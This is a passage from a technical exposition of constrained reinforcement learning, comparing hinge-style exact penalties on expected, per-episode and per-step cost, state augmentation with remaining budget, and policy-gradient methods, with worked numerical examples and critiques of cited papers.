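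They add that a hard constraint can also violate continuity. The claim is correct, but their printed example doesn't show it, because the example needs RR to be infeasible and RR meets the constraint. In the running example, suppose every policy over the budget ranks below every policy within it. Then p = 0.1 ranks between p = 0.3 and p = 1. Mixing any amount of p = 1 into p = 0.3 breaks the budget and drops the mixture below p = 0.1, so no mixture ties with p = 0.1. Under the hinge with κ = 2, the mixture with p = 0.5 does tie with p = 0.1, since both score 0.1. The exact penalty therefore removes the jump at the budget, but it still violates independence.

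A designer can set a budget on an average without being irrational. Independence is persuasive for the coins because the chocolate on tails has no bearing on whether an apple is better than a banana. But when the limit applies to an average over many episodes, the cost of the other episodes determines how much this one can cost.

### The same optimal policies

The weakest of the three demands is that the reward have the same optima as P_κ. This must mean the same set of optima, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the constrained optimum. In the running example with κ = 2, the only maximiser of P_κ is p = 0.3. A per-step reward is maximised only at p = 0, only at p = 1, or at every p, so it cannot have the same set of optima.

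*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) proves a more general version for problems that minimise a convex function f of the occupancy measure. Its Lemma 1 states that, for some MDP and some convex f, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as f. Like Szepesvári's argument about λ*, the proof relies on every reward having a deterministic optimal policy, whereas for some f no deterministic policy is optimal. The paper's example of such an f is negative entropy, which is minimised by spreading visits as evenly as possible.

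The lemma establishes that such problems exist, but not whether any particular f is one of them. The hinge belongs to the family because −P_κ is convex in the occupancy measure, and the running example shows that the conclusion can hold for it. Zahavy and colleagues find that a sequence of changing rewards is enough for the average of the policies to converge to a solution. This is consistent with the lemma, although the paper's title may seem to contradict it.

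A fixed reward can sometimes have the same optima as P_κ. In a finite CMDP, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. The maximisers of any reward form a complete face, which may be a single corner, an edge, something larger or the entire polytope. Every face is also the set of maximisers of some reward. So a reward with the same optima exists exactly when the optima of P_κ form a complete face.

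It follows that any per-step reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but an objective can meet this condition and still not be equivalent to a per-step reward. With two actions and κ = 1, the optima are all p from 0.3 to 1, which includes "always A". Any reward under which p = 0.3 and p = 1 tie also makes p = 0 tie with them, so it cannot make p from 0.3 to 1 the only optima.

With action M included and κ = 2, always choosing M earns 0.6, uses exactly the budget of 0.3 and is the only optimum. The ordinary reward r − c is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for M, so it has the same only optimum. A designer who needs only the optimal policy could train on r − c here. But r − c still ranks the actions incorrectly, because it ties A and B while P₂ scores B 0.4 higher. The match also depends on M's cost being equal to the budget. If the designer raises the budget to 0.4, the best policy chooses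 M six times in seven and A otherwise, and no fixed reward has that policy as its only optimum.

More generally, Skalse and Abate note that any stationary deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. One such reward equals 1 when the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. But the designer must already know the policy to write this reward down.

### Cost at one step and cost at another

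The examples so far have had one decision per episode. With several steps, the hinge also does not split into a separate penalty for each step. Suppose the budget is 1 and changing the policy at one step adds 0.5 to expected cost. The penalty for that change depends on the expected cost of the other steps.

| Expected cost of the other steps | Total after the change | Increase in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
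| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2κ |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4κ |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5κ |

If the penalty were a sum of one charge per step, each depending only on that step's expected cost, the last column would have the same entry in every row. A fixed multiplier does give 0.5λ in every row.

Penalizing each step, in order, for the amount it adds to the excess from earlier steps gives penalties that sum to the hinge. But the penalty for a late step depends on the expected cost of the earlier steps, so it changes with the policy.

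### Why the ordinary Bellman equation fails

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rest on the Bellman equation. For an ordinary reward, let V(s) be the largest expected return from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The best action in s depends only on the reward for each action and on the states that may follow. Rewards from earlier steps and other episodes add a constant, so the agent can ignore them.

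Under the hinge, the best action probabilities in one state can depend on the cost in another state that the same episode never visits. Suppose half of all episodes start in state s₁, where the agent chooses between A and B as before, and half start in state s₂, where the only action has reward 0 and cost y. Each episode still has one decision, and the budget is still 0.3. Expected cost is 0.5p + 0.5y, where p is the probability of choosing A in s₁. With κ = 2, the optimal policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.3. The best p is therefore 0.6 if y = 0 and 0.2 if y = 0.4, even though no episode starting in s₁ incurs the cost y.

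A Bellman equation for s₁ contains only the rewards and costs of the actions available in s₁ and the values of the states that follow. These are the same in both cases, so the equation cannot produce 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other. Recording the cost incurred so far in the episode would not help, because that cost is zero in s₁ in both cases.

*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) studies objectives that are concave functions of the occupancy measure. One of its examples is expected reward minus a weighted penalty on J_C − d, which is P_κ when the penalty is a hinge. According to the paper, once the objective is no longer a sum over steps, the Bellman equation fails, and so does dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones. Q-learning and temporal-difference learning depend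 on the same equation, so they don't apply either. The value function, which these methods learn, is not well defined for such an objective.

This applies to a single value function for the whole of P_κ. For a fixed policy, J_R and J_C are still ordinary returns, so a reward critic and a cost critic each satisfy their own Bellman equation. The reward r − λ*c also has a Bellman equation, but A and B tie under it in s₁ for both values of y, as in the original example.

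### A plan that stops looking optimal midway

By Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy that is optimal for an ordinary reward from the start is also optimal from every state it may reach. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that this principle can fail under a limit on expected frequencies, even when the optimal policy is unique.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example, which uses long-run averages instead of discounted sums. The expected fraction of time the agent spends in a set of bad states must be at most 0.125. With probability 0.5, the agent enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where action a leads to a region that pays $10 a step, and action b leads to one that pays $20 a step, with 0.1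 of the time in bad states.

At the start, a plan to choose b has an expected frequency of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which is over the limit, so the agent must plan to choose a. Once the agent is in y, it can no longer end up in the unlucky region. The expected frequency for b is then 0.1, which is within the limit, and b gives twice the reward of a.

Replacing the hard limit with a hinge leads to the same conflict. From the start, a earns $5 a step on average, while b earns $10 minus a penalty of 0.025κ, so a is better whenever κ exceeds 200. From y, b earns $20 with no penalty, however large κ is.

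Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan remains optimal in y, but for a different limit. The unlucky region uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the allowed 0.125, leaving 0.025. Because the agent reaches y only half the time, the limit in y becomes 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, which rules out action b. In the example with s₁ and s₂, the same calculation gives (0.3 − 0.5y)/0.5, which is 0.6 or 0.2. A Bellman-style method would need this remaining allowance, which depends on costs in parts of the problem that the agent can no longer reach.

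The adjusted limit can also be far too lax. In another of their examples, a person must limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3 and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because wins are so rare that going broke after one hardly affects the average.

Haviv proposed requiring every run to meet the limit with probability one. That prevents the squandering, but it leaves his own example with no acceptable policy, because half the runs enter the region with a frequency of 0.2. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what a decision can influence. The unlucky region would then be exempt, and b would be the right choice from the start and in y.

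That solves a different problem, though, since the overall frequency rises to 0.15. If the limit of 0.125 applies to the average over all runs, the right action is a, even in y. An agent that replans in y with a fresh limit of 0.125 will choose b and push the average over the limit.

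## Penalties placed on a step, an episode or an expectation

The exact penalty applies the hinge to the expected total cost. Programs for safe reinforcement learning often apply it instead to the cost of each step or the total cost of each episode. Both of these penalties are averages of a quantity computed on single episodes, so a per-step reward can reproduce them, provided that the agent can observe the accumulated cost when the penalty depends on it. The impossibility proof therefore rules them out as general substitutes for the exact penalty, and they also enforce different limits.

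To compare the penalties, take a policy whose episodes last two steps. Half the episodes cost 2 at the first step and 0 at the second, written (2, 0), and the other half cost (0, 0). There is no discounting, the budget d is 1, and each step's share of it is 0.5. In the table, c_t is the cost of step t, d_t is its share of the budget, and C is the episode's total cost.

| Penalty | Charge per unit of weight | Charge in the example | The charge is zero when |
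|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost | E[Σ_t c_t] | 1 | no episode costs anything |
| Hinge on each step | E[Σ_t max(0, c_t − d_t)] | 0.75 | every step of every episode stays within its share |
| Hinge on each episode | E[max(0, C − d)] | 0.5 | every episode stays within the budget |
| Hinge on the expected total | max(0, E[C] − d) | 0 | the average over episodes stays within the budget |

Half the episodes exceed the first step's share by 1.5 and the budget by 1, so the average penalty is 0.75 when applied per step and 0.5 when applied per episode. The average total cost is exactly 1, which equals the budget, so the penalty on the expectation is zero.

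The three hinges always come in this order:

max(0, E[C] − d) ≤ E[max(0, C − d)],
max(0, C − d) = max(0, Σ_t (c_t − d_t)) ≤ Σ_t max(0, c_t − d_t).

In each line, the right-hand side is at least zero and at least the quantity inside the hinge on the left. Averaging the second line over episodes shows that the step hinge is at least as large as the episode hinge. If costs are never negative, the weighted cost is at least as large as all three hinges.

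The episode hinge and the hinge on the expected total are equal when all episodes fall on the same side of the budget. This always happens if the policy and the environment are both deterministic, so testing a program on a deterministic problem cannot show which of the two it uses. In code they differ only in whether the hinge is applied before or after averaging. Applying it after averaging the totals in a batch estimates the penalty on the expected total, up to sampling error, while applying it to each total before averaging gives the episode penalty.

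Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the corresponding limits as separate problems. They note that limits that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than limits on an average. The running example is an extreme case, because every episode with A overspends by 0.7. With an episode hinge, the objective is p(1 − 0.7κ), so the best policy is p = 1 when κ is below about 1.43 and p = 0 when κ is above it. No weight makes p = 0.3 the only optimum.

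### How the episode hinge becomes a reward for each step

The episode hinge depends on a total that is known only at the end. To turn it into a per-step reward, the designer adds the cost spent so far, z_t, to the state, and charges each step for the increase in overspending:

charge at step t = max(0, z_t + c_t − d) − max(0, z_t − d).

The first term at one step equals the second term at the next, so they cancel in the sum and leave max(0, C − d).

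Suppose the budget is 1 and the four steps of an episode cost 0.6, 0, 0.7 and 0.5. The running total is 0.6, 0.6, 1.3 and 1.8, and the charges are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The charges add up to 0.8, the amount by which the episode exceeded its budget. The third step costs 0.7 but adds a charge of only 0.3, because 0.4 of the budget remained. If the running total had already reached 1, the same step would add 0.7. The charge is therefore a function of the action and the augmented state (s, z), not of the original state and action alone. The Bellman equation holds on the augmented states, and any standard algorithm applies.

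When costs are discounted, *Sauté RL* (2022) records the remaining budget divided by γ^t, which makes the update independent of time: z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ, starting from z_0 = d. If each step then carries a penalty of γ max(0, −z_{t+1}) − max(0, −z_t), the discounted sum of the penalties equals the discounted overspending. Because the record starts at the budget itself, a single policy can learn to work with several budgets, as the experiments in *Sauté RL* show. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a similar record, the number of units of damage the agent is still allowed, and argues that a policy needs no other memory.

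A finite weight is enough to enforce the budget in every episode if some policy can meet it and the augmented problem is finite. Let X = max(0, C − d) be an episode's overspending. The requirement is E[X] ≤ 0, and its exact penalty is κ max(0, E[X]). Since X is never negative, this penalty equals κE[X], an ordinary expected cost on the augmented states. This case is an exception to the impossibility proof because no policy can bring E[X] below its budget of zero. In the running example, the threshold for κ is the 1.43 found above.

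Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget differently. If costs are never negative, an episode stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than the budget left at that step. They extend this to the expected total by requiring each step's expected cost to be at most the expected remaining budget. But that limit depends on the policy's average cost at earlier steps, so it changes with the policy, and the agent cannot calculate it from the current episode.

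*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) claims that recording the remaining budget is often crucial for limits on average cost too. In a finite CMDP with discounting, recording the budget cannot raise the best achievable reward, because some policy without memory already attains it. Recording it could still make learning easier, or supply information that the original state lacks.

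### Jiang and colleagues' penalty on overspending episodes

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalizes only the episodes that exceed the limit. At the step where the total cost crosses the limit, the paper's main penalty is λ times that total, and at each later step it is λ times that step's cost. In the four-step episode above with λ = 1, the penalties are 0, 0, 1.3 and 0.5, which sum to 1.8. Unlike a hinge, which would give 0.8, this penalty jumps from 0 to λd at the limit.

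A variant charges only the excess, so it is the episode hinge. Jiang and colleagues prove that its optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy whose average overspending is at most β, a bound that depends on λ and tends to zero as λ grows. Both versions divide the charge by γ^t because they discount rewards but not costs. The charge then depends on the time, so strictly the state must also include the time.

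They also claim to cover limits on expected cost. Under their theorem, which uses the main penalty, the optimal policy for the penalised problem has an expected cost of at most d if λ ≥ (R_free − R_strict)/φ. Here R_free is the best expected reward without any limit, R_strict is the best expected reward among policies that keep every episode within the limit, and φ is the gap between d and the most that within-limit episodes can contribute to expected cost under any policy.

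The optimal policy scores at least R_strict, since the strict policy incurs no penalty. Its reward is at most R_free, so its expected penalty is at most R_free − R_strict. That penalty is λ times the contribution of overspending episodes to expected cost, so the contribution is at most φ. The other episodes contribute at most d − φ, so the total expected cost is at most d.

This shows that the policy meets the limit, but not that it earns the most reward among policies that do. In the running example, R_free = 1, R_strict = 0 and φ = 0.3, so the theorem requires λ ≥ 3.33. Every episode with a cost also overspends, so the objective is (1 − λ)p, as with a fixed multiplier. It is highest at p = 0, which earns no reward, although p = 0.3 also meets the limit and earns 0.3. The theorem is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the mixture argument shows that no charge on individual episodes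 can make p = 0.3 the unique optimum.

The theorem also requires that costs be non-negative, that some policy keep every episode within the limit, and that φ be positive. Adding action M, with reward 0.6 and cost 0.3, makes φ zero, because always choosing M brings the total cost exactly to the limit. The theorem then gives no finite λ, although any λ above 0.4 makes M the best choice. The method also does better than a fixed multiplier here. At λ = 3, a weighted cost makes B the best action, while Jiang and colleagues' penalty does not penalize M and selects it.

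Their own example shows that a method can meet a limit on average cost without getting the most reward the limit allows. Two routes have reward 8 and cost 5, a third has reward 3 and cost 3, the limit is 4, and each route must have a probability of at least 0.1. Once λ is high enough, their method takes the third route 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 4. (They give the expected cost as 3.8, but their figures imply 3.4.) Taking the third route half the time would give an expected cost of exactly 4 and an expected reward of 5.5.

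*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, calls the formulation "equivalent" to constrained reinforcement learning, which is too strong for expected cost. The 2024 abstract adds that raising the penalty always yields a policy within the limit, unlike in primal-dual methods, which adjust a multiplier during training. But in a finite CMDP, a large enough fixed multiplier also meets any limit that can be met, because the best policy under it has the lowest possible expected cost.

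### What the benchmarks tested

Jiang and colleagues built two algorithms. Safe DQN adds the record and the penalty to a deep Q-learning method for discrete actions, and Safe SAC adds them to soft actor-critic, which trains a policy with an entropy bonus. They averaged each result over five runs and reported most results as curves.

The first benchmark is an 8 × 8 grid with 18 pits. The agent gains a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. Each pit adds a cost between 1 and 1.5, and the limit on expected cost is 2. Both algorithms met the limit after 1,000 episodes. A competing method based on Lyapunov functions earned more reward but exceeded the limit by more than twice its value, and another, BVF, also exceeded it. On a simulated highway, with a limit of 8 on time spent speeding in the rightmost lane, Safe SAC earned high rewards within the limit. On two navigation tasks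 from Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 15, it earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. CPO, a well-known policy-gradient method for CMDPs, matched its reward but exceeded the limit.

The results don't isolate the penalty's effect, because Safe SAC has other safeguards. It searches for actions whose estimated total cost stays within the limit, and when the policy is unsafe, the update reduces cost and ignores reward. The weight λ also changes during training. It starts at 2, and the algorithm multiplies it by 0.95 whenever every recent episode has stayed below the limit, down to a floor of 0.1. The schedule therefore depends on the recent episode with the highest cost, while the benchmark limits the average.

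In an ablation on the grid, Safe SAC needed the penalty as well as the record and action filter to perform well. On the highway, the record and filter were enough for safety but left the policy overcautious, which the changing penalty corrected. Fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked on the grid, but only 1 did well on the highway, where larger weights came close to forbidding any overspending. Safe DQN failed to reach the goal in a puddle-crossing task and to merge into traffic in another task. Jiang and colleagues attribute the merging failure to the number of combinations of state and recorded cost.

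### A record that runs on between episodes

State augmentation can reach an average limit if the record of past cost never resets. Suppose the agent in the running example faces 1,000 episodes in a row with a total budget of 300. Under a hinge penalty on the whole run's total cost, with any κ above 1, the agent does best by choosing A exactly 300 times. This gives a reward of 0.3 per episode, as much as the constrained optimum, without randomising. Because the penalty now applies to the whole run, the mixture argument still holds for mixtures of runs. However, the agent may choose A in the first 300 episodes and B in the other 700, which is acceptable only if the timing of the cost doesn't matter.

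*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) develops this idea for tasks that continue without resets. The per-step penalty is the change in a smoothed hinge function of accumulated violation. The hinge's maximum slope is 2/ζ, where ζ is a known margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. Since λ* is at most 1/ζ, this maximum slope is above λ*, as the exact penalty theorem requires. The slope of a squared penalty would have no such cap, so the per-step rewards could grow with the length of the run.

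The paper proves that over T steps, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as √T, so their per-step averages tend to zero. The algorithm handles only problems small enough to store in a table, and the record makes that table much larger. The record can take up to 4T^{3/2} + 1 values, or about 23 million for T = 32,000, the length of the test runs. In those tests, averaged over ten runs, lost reward and violation both grew more slowly than T, while two of the competing algorithms had violations that grew in proportion to T.

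### A hinge at each state in SafeRL-Kit

Another early use of the hinge came from the group behind P3O. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a software package for testing safe driving, introduced a method called Exact Penalty Optimization, or EPO. Its loss is

E_s[ −Q(s, π(s)) + κ max(0, Q_c(s, π(s)) − ε) ],

where Q and Q_c are critics for future reward and future cost, ε is the cost limit, and the average runs over states stored from earlier training. The hinge is inside the average. EPO therefore limits the expected future cost from each stored state separately, and a state with cost to spare cannot make up for one that is over the limit.

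In the earlier example with two starting states, when episodes from s₂ have zero cost, the hinge on the expected total allows A in 60% of the episodes that start in s₁, because the zero-cost episodes offset A's cost. A hinge at each starting state allows A in 30% of them, and an episode hinge allows it in none. EPO also applies its limit to states in the middle of an episode, where it ignores the cost the agent has already accumulated.

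Zhang and colleagues chose this form to simplify Feasible Actor-Critic, which trains a neural network to give every state its own multiplier. EPO replaces that network with one constant. Their theorem requires κ to be at least the largest multiplier, but, as with P_κ, the solution sets are guaranteed to match only when κ is strictly larger. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), a later paper from the group, keeps the hinge inside the average. It warns that the multiplier may be infinite in critically dangerous states, where the penalty gives only a rough first solution for a second stage to improve.

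EPO was tested with κ = 5 and ε = 0.1 over five seeds. In SpeedLimit, where a car earns reward for driving but must stay below 1.5 metres per second, EPO had a reward of 685 and 5.4 unsafe steps per episode. Feasible Actor-Critic had 632 and 7.8, and a method with a single adjusted multiplier had 566 and 7.3. In the MetaDrive traffic simulator, EPO reached the destination 73% of the time with 4.3 unsafe steps, Feasible Actor-Critic 68% of the time with 3.3, and the single-multiplier method 74% of the time with 9.2. Small values of κ sometimes failed to control the cost, while all sufficiently large values gave almost the same learning curves, as expected of an exact penalty.

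EPO still didn't meet its limit. If the expected discounted cost from every state were at most 0.1, with the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, any 100 consecutive steps would contain at most about 0.27 unsafe steps on average. That allows about 1.4 unsafe steps in a 500-step SpeedLimit episode and 2.7 in a 1,000-step MetaDrive episode, but EPO averaged 5.4 and 4.3. The results support EPO as a practical method for reducing unsafe steps, but they don't show that it found the constrained optimum.

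### When the limit belongs to the episode

An average limit suits costs that accumulate in one place, such as a factory's yearly emissions or a fleet's fuel bill, where a low-cost episode offsets a high-cost one. Many safety limits, however, must hold in every episode. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. Energy left over from one trip does not make up for running out on another. The same applies to a patient's maximum dose of a drug. A hinge on the expected total is the wrong objective for such limits, because it allows some episodes to exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it.

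The designer should then use the episode hinge and include the remaining budget in the state. The penalty falls on the step that exceeds the budget, and an ordinary reward critic can learn it. The policy can also adapt to how much budget is left, for example by driving normally on a full battery and slowly on a low one. A policy that cannot observe the remaining budget has to be cautious all the time or risk running out.

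If the designer tolerates a small probability of failure, the constraint is again on an average over episodes. Suppose an empty battery is acceptable on 1% of trips. If the cost is 1 at the step when the battery runs out and 0 at every other step, the expected cumulative cost equals the probability of failure, and its limit is 0.01. A penalty that lets the policy use the whole 1% but no more again needs a hinge outside the expectation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more cautious and limits the expected number of unsafe steps to the allowed probability δ. Without discounting, this guarantees that at most a fraction δ of episodes are ever unsafe. It is stricter than limiting that fraction directly, because an episode with ten unsafe steps counts ten times rather than once.

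## The policy gradient of the hinge and the estimates it needs

In general, no fixed reward ranks policies as the exact penalty P_κ does, but a policy-gradient algorithm doesn't need one. For each update, it needs only the direction in which a small change to the current policy raises the objective, and an ordinary reward can supply that direction for one policy at a time.

### The gradient below and above the budget

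Let θ be the policy's parameters and let ∇ denote the derivative with respect to θ. The hinge max(0, J_C − d) is constant below the budget and rises one for one with J_C above it. By the chain rule,

∇P_κ = ∇J_R when J_C < d,
∇P_κ = ∇J_R − κ∇J_C when J_C > d.

*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) gives the general form of the gradient for a smooth function of several expected returns. It is a weighted sum of the gradients of the returns, where each weight is the partial derivative of the function with respect to that return, evaluated at the current policy's true returns. For P_κ, the weight on J_R is always 1, and the weight on J_C is either 0 or −κ.

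Policy gradients are linear in the reward, so ∇J_R − κ∇J_C is the policy gradient of r − κc. The pseudo-reward for P_κ is therefore r below the budget and r − κc above it. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, define pseudo-rewards for any differentiable function F of the occupancy measure. The chain rule gives

∇F = Σ_{s,a} (∂F/∂ρ(s, a)) ∇ρ(s, a).

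The return of a fixed reward g has the gradient Σ_{s,a} g(s, a) ∇ρ(s, a). This equals the gradient of F if g(s, a) is the derivative ∂F/∂ρ(s, a) at the current policy. That derivative is the pseudo-reward. When F is linear, the derivative is the same for every policy, so the pseudo-reward is an ordinary fixed reward.

With the hinge, whether the pseudo-reward is r or r − κc depends on J_C, and therefore on the whole policy. Take the earlier example with two starting states, where episodes from s₂ always have cost y. If the agent chooses A half the time in s₁ and y is 0, expected cost is 0.25, which is below the budget of 0.3, so the pseudo-reward in s₁ is r. If y rises to 0.2, expected cost is 0.35 and the pseudo-reward in s₁ becomes r − κc, although nothing in s₁ has changed.

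A pseudo-reward has the right gradient only at the policy for which the algorithm computed it. In the running example at p = 0.2, the pseudo-reward is r, and an agent fully trained on r would end at p = 1. There, with κ = 2, the pseudo-reward is r − 2c, and an agent fully trained on that would end at p = 0, where the pseudo-reward is r again. The algorithm therefore has to take small steps and check J_C between them.

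### The kink at the budget

When J_C equals d, the slope of the hinge jumps from 0 to 1, and P_κ usually has no gradient. At such a corner, optimisation theory accepts any slope between the two. The possible directions are then

∇J_R − w∇J_C, for any weight w from 0 to κ.

The constrained optimum usually lies at this corner, and the policy can stay there because one of these weights, λ*, balances reward against cost. A constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, so ∇J_R − λ*∇J_C is zero wherever the parameters can move freely. The weight λ* is admissible because it is smaller than κ.

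If training adjusts p directly in the running example, ∇J_R and ∇J_C are both 1, and the direction at the kink is 1 − w, which is zero at w = λ* = 1. But an algorithm that only checks whether the policy is over budget always uses a weight of 0 or κ. With a step size of 0.01 and κ = 2, a policy at p = 0.305 falls to 0.295, rises to 0.305 and keeps alternating.

With κ = 10, the same policy falls from 0.305 to 0.215 and needs nine steps to climb back, so its average is only 0.26. It is over the budget in one step out of ten, so the average weight is 10/10 = 1. The average weight is also 1 at κ = 2, where half the steps use a weight of 2. It must equal λ* in both cases because p ends each cycle where it began. A larger κ leaves the optimum of P_κ unchanged but pushes the policy further below the budget after every crossing, and a smaller step size reduces these swings.

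### A multiplier that responds to the policy

The hinge is also the solution of a small maximisation problem:

κ max(0, x) = max over λ from 0 to κ of λx.

For a given x, the product λx is a straight line in λ, so its maximum is at an end of the interval. If x is positive, the best λ is κ and the maximum is κx. If x is negative, the best λ is 0 and the maximum is 0. If x is zero, every λ gives 0. Putting x = J_C(π) − d into the definition of P_κ gives

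P_κ(π) = J_R(π) − max over λ from 0 to κ of λ(J_C(π) − d) = min over λ from 0 to κ of L(π, λ).

So the exact penalty is a Lagrangian whose multiplier λ depends on the policy. For each policy, λ is whichever value from 0 to κ minimizes the objective. In the running example with κ = 2, the Lagrangian at p = 0.2 is 0.2 + 0.1λ, which is lowest at λ = 0. At p = 0.5 it is 0.5 − 0.2λ, which is lowest at λ = 2.

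If λ had no upper limit, the minimum would be minus infinity for every policy over the budget, which would enforce the original hard constraint. Capping λ at κ makes the penalty finite.

A multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training can have the same cap:

λ ← min(κ, max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))).

Suppose κ = 2 and expected cost stays at 0.5, which is 0.2 over the budget. With η = 0.01, each update adds 0.002, so λ needs 1,000 updates to rise from 0 to 2. With η = 10, one update is enough. A very large η makes the rule behave like the hinge, because λ jumps to 0 or κ after almost every measurement. A small η makes it behave more like RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian, in which λ still reflects past excess cost after the policy has returned to the budget.

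### The game between a policy player and a cost player

Zahavy and colleagues use the same idea to minimise any convex function of the occupancy measure. They describe training as a game between two players. In each round, a cost player sets the reward and a policy player trains on it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The cost player's options come from the Fenchel conjugate, which is used to write a convex function as the maximum of a family of linear ones. The identity above already writes −P_κ in this form. The cost player can set any reward r − λc with λ from 0 to κ, and the budget enters through a constant term λd. Zahavy and colleagues work out a similar case, in which the objective is the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and an expert's. The cost player there can choose any cost vector with norm at most 1, for a suitable norm, much as it can choose any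 λ up to κ in the hinge game.

Capping the multiplier makes the task easier for the cost player, which then always has a best response. Zahavy and colleagues note that, with hard constraints, some simple strategies for the cost player are difficult to use because the Lagrangian has no finite maximum for some policies.

One such strategy is to follow the leader, which means choosing the λ that would have done best against all earlier policies taken together. For a differentiable objective, this amounts to using the pseudo-reward at the average of the earlier occupancy measures. In the running example with κ = 2, suppose the first policy is p = 0. The average is below 0.3, so the cost player sets the reward r and the policy player responds with p = 1. The average is now 0.5, so the next reward is r − 2c and the next policy is p = 0. If the game continues in this way, the averages are

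0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.4, 0.33, 0.29, 0.38, …

Every policy in the sequence is deterministic, yet the average approaches 0.3. In general, the guarantee depends on each player's regret, which is how much worse its choices did than the best single choice in hindsight. If both players' average regret after K rounds is of order 1/√K, the averaged policy is within order 1/√K of the best possible value. For constrained problems, Zahavy and colleagues instead list online mirror descent as the cost player. Its simplest form changes λ by a gradient step, as the capped rule above does.

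The guarantee applies to the average over the policies, so to use it the designer must keep all of them and draw one at random before each episode. Averaging the parameters of neural networks would give a different policy, with no guarantee about its expected cost.

### Three quantities to estimate

An algorithm that trains on P_κ needs to know three things about the current policy:

- the level of J_C, to decide which side of the budget the policy is on;
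- the gradient of J_C, which matters only above the budget;
- the gradient of J_R, which matters everywhere.

For most nonlinear objectives, the algorithm would need to estimate the entire occupancy measure. Barakat and colleagues point out that a table of visit counts for every state-action pair becomes unmanageable in large problems, so they fit a probability distribution to the visited states instead. With the hinge, P_κ depends on the occupancy measure only through J_R and J_C, and the pseudo-reward only through J_C, so the algorithm can estimate a single average cost instead of the whole measure.

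The gradient of J_C does not reveal its level. In the running example it is 1 at every p, whether the policy is far below the budget or far above it. The same is true of the advantages that most policy-gradient algorithms use. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the expected future cost after taking action a in state s, minus the average over the policy's own actions there. The gradient is

∇J_C = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) A_C(s, a) ∇log π(a | s),

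and the same formula with A_R gives ∇J_R. Because the advantage subtracts the average, two policies with very different total costs can have the same advantages. The algorithm has to measure J_C separately, usually by averaging the total cost of complete episodes.

### Why reward and cost need separate critics

Ganesh and Aggarwal define a separate value function and advantage for each return, and combine the advantages only when they compute the gradient. For the hinge, the combined advantage is A_R − wA_C, where w is either 0 or κ. When the policy crosses the budget, w changes immediately, without affecting the accuracy of either critic.

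A designer could instead train one critic on the pseudo-reward, but its target would change each time the policy crossed the budget. Suppose two actions lead to states with the same expected future reward but expected future costs of 5 and 15. Below the budget, the pseudo-reward is r, so the critic correctly gives both states the same value. As soon as the policy goes over the budget with κ = 2, the second state should be worth 20 less than the first, but the critic still values them equally. If each update closes 1% of the gap, the critic's estimate of the difference is still wrong by about 7 after 100 updates.

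By then the policy may have crossed the budget again. If it stays near the budget and crosses often, the single critic learns approximately the value function of a fixed-multiplier penalty, r − w̄c, where w̄ is the average of the weights it was trained on.

The harm from an outdated critic depends on how the algorithm uses it. Some algorithms take the sampled reward and cost from the rest of the episode and subtract the critic's value for the current state only to reduce noise. An outdated critic then makes the gradient noisier but leaves its average correct, because the subtracted value does not depend on the action. Other algorithms reduce sampling by using the critic's value for the next state in place of the rest of the episode. The next state depends on the action, so an outdated critic can push the policy in the wrong direction.

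Zahavy and colleagues study a game in which the policy player also faces a known reward that keeps changing. They conjecture that any reinforcement learning algorithm can be adapted to this setting, and prove it for UCRL2, which learns the transition probabilities and recomputes its plan each round. The conjecture is easiest to believe for algorithms of this kind, because what they learn about transitions remains valid when the reward changes. Separate critics have a similar advantage, because neither V_R nor V_C depends on w, but like any critic they go out of date as the policy changes.

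### When one episode decides the switch

Even with good critics, the algorithm can fail because it must estimate from samples whether J_C is above d. In the running example at p = 0.2, the expected cost is 0.2, which is within the budget, so the true gradient of the penalty is zero.

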